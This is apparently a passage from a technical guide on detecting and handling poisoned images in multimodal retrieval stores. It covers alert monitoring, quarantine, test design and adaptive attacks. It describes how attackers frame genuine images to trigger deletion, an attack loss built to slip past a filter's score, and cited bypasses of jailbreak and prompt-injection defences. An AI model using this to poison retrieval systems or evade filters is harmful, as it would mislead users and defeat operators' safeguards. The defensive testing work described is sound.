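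The collection also drifts as users upload new kinds of images, which the operator can detect by watching the number of alerts. With 10,000 uploads a day and a target rate of 0.1%, the operator should expect about ten alerts a day, usually between four and sixteen. Thirty alerts could mean a camera shop has joined the site or an attack has begun, so someone should look at the images before changing the threshold. Automatically recalibrating on recent uploads would let a patient attacker raise the threshold gradually.

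### Checks on arrival and scans of the whole store

A check on arrival can stop a poisoned image before any user sees it, but it can't account for later near-duplicates or caption changes. A scan of the whole store can account for them, but if scans run weekly, an image that arrives at a random time is available for an average of three and a half days before the next scan.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, checking 10,000 uploads a day produces about ten false alerts a day, while a first scan of a million stored images produces about 1,000 at once. Later scans will mostly flag the same harmless images, so the operator should record which ones reviewers have cleared. A clearance should expire if the image's caption or the encoder changes.

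It seems sensible to run the hash, norm and embedding-shift tests when an image arrives, since they need little or no information about later uploads, and to repeat the density and retrieval-count checks periodically.

### Quarantine and deletion

Habler and colleagues suggest removing confirmed hubs, quarantining them or lowering their rank. Quarantine means keeping the image but leaving it out of search results until someone reviews it. Most alerts are false, so quarantine is much safer than automatic deletion. With the filter in the first example, automatic deletion would remove more than 200 genuine images for every poisoned one.

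Quarantine also does harm if the queue is long. One full-time reviewer checking 12 images an hour would need about 21 weeks to clear 10,000, and users couldn't find the genuine ones until they were reviewed. An operator could quarantine only the images with the highest scores and leave the other flagged images searchable while they await review.

Attackers can exploit either response by making genuine images look suspicious. Copies and hash collisions can do this, and so can a density check. In the earlier example with one number per embedding, four volcano pictures were at positions 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the one at 8 had a local outlier factor (LOF) of 2. If an attacker adds three images at 8.50, 8.51 and 8.52, the two nearest neighbours of the volcano at 8 are now in a very tight group. Its LOF rises to

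(0.51/0.02 + 0.51/0.01) / 2 ≈ 38

while the attacker's own images score 1.5 or less. A filter that deletes outliers would remove the genuine volcano and keep the images that framed it. To guard against this, the operator can recompute the score without recent uploads and release any older image whose score returns to normal.

Removal rules can discard genuine content even when nobody is attacking. The third stage of Mohanty and colleagues' filter queries three language models and, if their answers disagree, discards the least trusted passage and tries again. With no poison present, it discarded a genuine passage for 11 of 100 questions because the models had worded the same fact differently.

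### What a fair test includes

A test should measure recall separately for each kind of poison: exact copies, perturbed variants, images aimed at one query, images at cluster centres, hubs, realistic edits and unaltered images with false captions. Overall recall depends on how many of each kind the test contains. A filter that catches every copy and no realistic edits has 90% recall on a test of 90% copies and 10% edits, but only 10% recall if those proportions are reversed.

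Each attack must also work on the test system before the operator adds the filter. Ju and colleagues tried attacks that pair a copy of the query's photograph with misleading text. The system they tested writes its own captions, which replaced the attacker's text. The attacks succeeded only 2.3% of the time, so even a filter that removed nothing would have appeared effective.

Tests should vary the number of planted images per query from one, which forms no group, to more than the number retrieved. The test store should be as large as the real one, because size affects both the attack and the filter. When *Vis-Poison* used CLIP to search photographs from COCO, the poisoned image ranked first for 88.65% of queries with 1,000 photographs in the store, 74.60% with 10,000 and 66.75% with 30,000. A larger store therefore makes the attack harder, but it also contains more accidental matches and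 natural hubs for the filter to flag.

The clean part of the test should include the images most likely to cause false alerts, such as product shots on white backgrounds, framed scans, forms made from one template, several photographs of the same scene and rare subjects. The operator should report the false positive rate for each of these groups and for the whole store. Calibrating on older images and testing on newer ones also shows how quickly the threshold goes out of date.

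### Attackers who know the filter

Simulating an adaptive attacker is the hardest part of testing a filter fairly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a usable definition of such an attacker as one who knows the defence's inputs and decision rules but not its weights, and can query the defended system for up to ten rounds. Tests of filters that use public hashes or encoders should not limit the number of queries.

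Detectors have a poor record against such attackers. Mohanty and colleagues recount that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. All ten failed once the attack targeted the statistic that the detector measured. A year later, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradients that attackers use to compute perturbations. Attacks designed for those defences got past them. Tramèr and colleagues later broke another thirteen defences.

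The same pattern appears in language-model defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and concluded that nobody should regard a defence as robust if it was tested only against fixed attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* notes that Zhan and colleagues also bypassed all eight defences they tried.

Recent adaptive tests of retrieval filters, all on text, vary greatly in how much effort went into evading the filter. Mohanty and colleagues changed the passages from *PoisonedRAG* in only two ways, removing the copied question and giving each document an ordinary title. The first stage of their filter, which looks for the copied question, had caught nearly all the poison on Natural Questions, but after these changes it missed all 500 documents. The table gives the share of questions for which the system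 gave the attacker's answer.

| Questions | Poison | No filter | Three-stage filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

Removing the question to adapt the attack lowered its success rate on the unprotected system from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions. The 62% success rate with the filter should therefore be compared with 56%, which means the filter made things slightly worse. Mohanty and colleagues blame the third stage for discarding genuine passages. That explanation is doubtful, because in their controlled test the third stage discarded genuine passages mainly when there was little or no poison.

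*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) reports a better result for a filter based on how a language model distributes its attention over the retrieved passages. Adaptive attacks on the filter succeeded 22.08% of the time on average and 35% at most, less often than attacks on the unprotected system. The researchers tuned the attack for the highest success rate and favoured queries on which earlier attacks had worked. This made the test reasonably demanding, but it used only 20 queries from each dataset.

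In the adaptive attacks that Cheng and colleagues describe as strong, GPT-4 or people reworded the poison. Neither version was optimised against the filter's scores, so the good results are little evidence of how the filter would perform against a determined attacker.

For an image filter, an adaptive test can follow these steps:

1. Add the filter's score s(x) to the quantity that the attack minimises:

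L(x) = L_retrieval(x) + λ · max(0, s(x) − t)

where t is the threshold and λ sets how much the attacker cares about passing. If s has no usable gradient, as with a hash or a retrieval count, use a smooth approximation or trial and error.

2. Try several values of λ and keep the one that works best for the attacker.
3. Run the finished images through the real filter to confirm that they pass. Mohanty and colleagues did this for every document before measuring attack success.
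4. Measure the attack's success with and without the filter, using the same adapted images.

Realistic edits need a different search, because their pixels may already look normal. The attacker can generate several edits of each photograph and keep the one with the lowest score.

### Attack success and detection rate

Many papers report only how much a defence reduces the attack success rate, which can fall even if the defence detects nothing. When *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* added more passages with correct answers to Natural Questions, the success rate of the black-box attack from *PoisonedRAG* fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% after a larger addition, because genuine passages took more of the top five places. On the original collection, a perplexity filter reduced the rate only to 60%, and a norm filter only to 61%.

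A filter with high recall can still let many attacks succeed. In Liu and colleagues' test, exact hashing caught 80% of the copied images, yet the attack succeeded on 54% of the InfoSeek queries.

The link between the two figures is the number of poisoned items that survive the filter and reach the model. If P(j) is the chance that j of them do, and g(j) is the attack's success rate in that case, then

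attack success = Σ P(j) · g(j)

Mohanty and colleagues measured g on Natural Questions, with five passages retrieved and their three models answering. The attack succeeded 2% of the time with no poisoned passages (the models' own errors), then 13%, 42%, 60%, 81% and 99% with one to five. Suppose an attacker plants five passages, a filter catches each independently, and genuine passages fill the gaps. The formula then gives these results:

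| Recall | Expected attack success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 9% |

Filters rarely catch poisoned images independently of one another, so two filters with the same recall can protect users differently. In one configuration, Ju and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time with one poisoned image and 95.2% with three. If an attacker planted three images for each query, a filter that always removed two would reduce the success rate to 22.8%. A filter that removed all three for two thirds of the queries and none for the rest would reduce it to about 32%, although both filters have a recall of 67%. Before choosing a filter, an operator can measure how the success rate changes with the number of poisoned images by planting different numbers of them in a test copy of the store.
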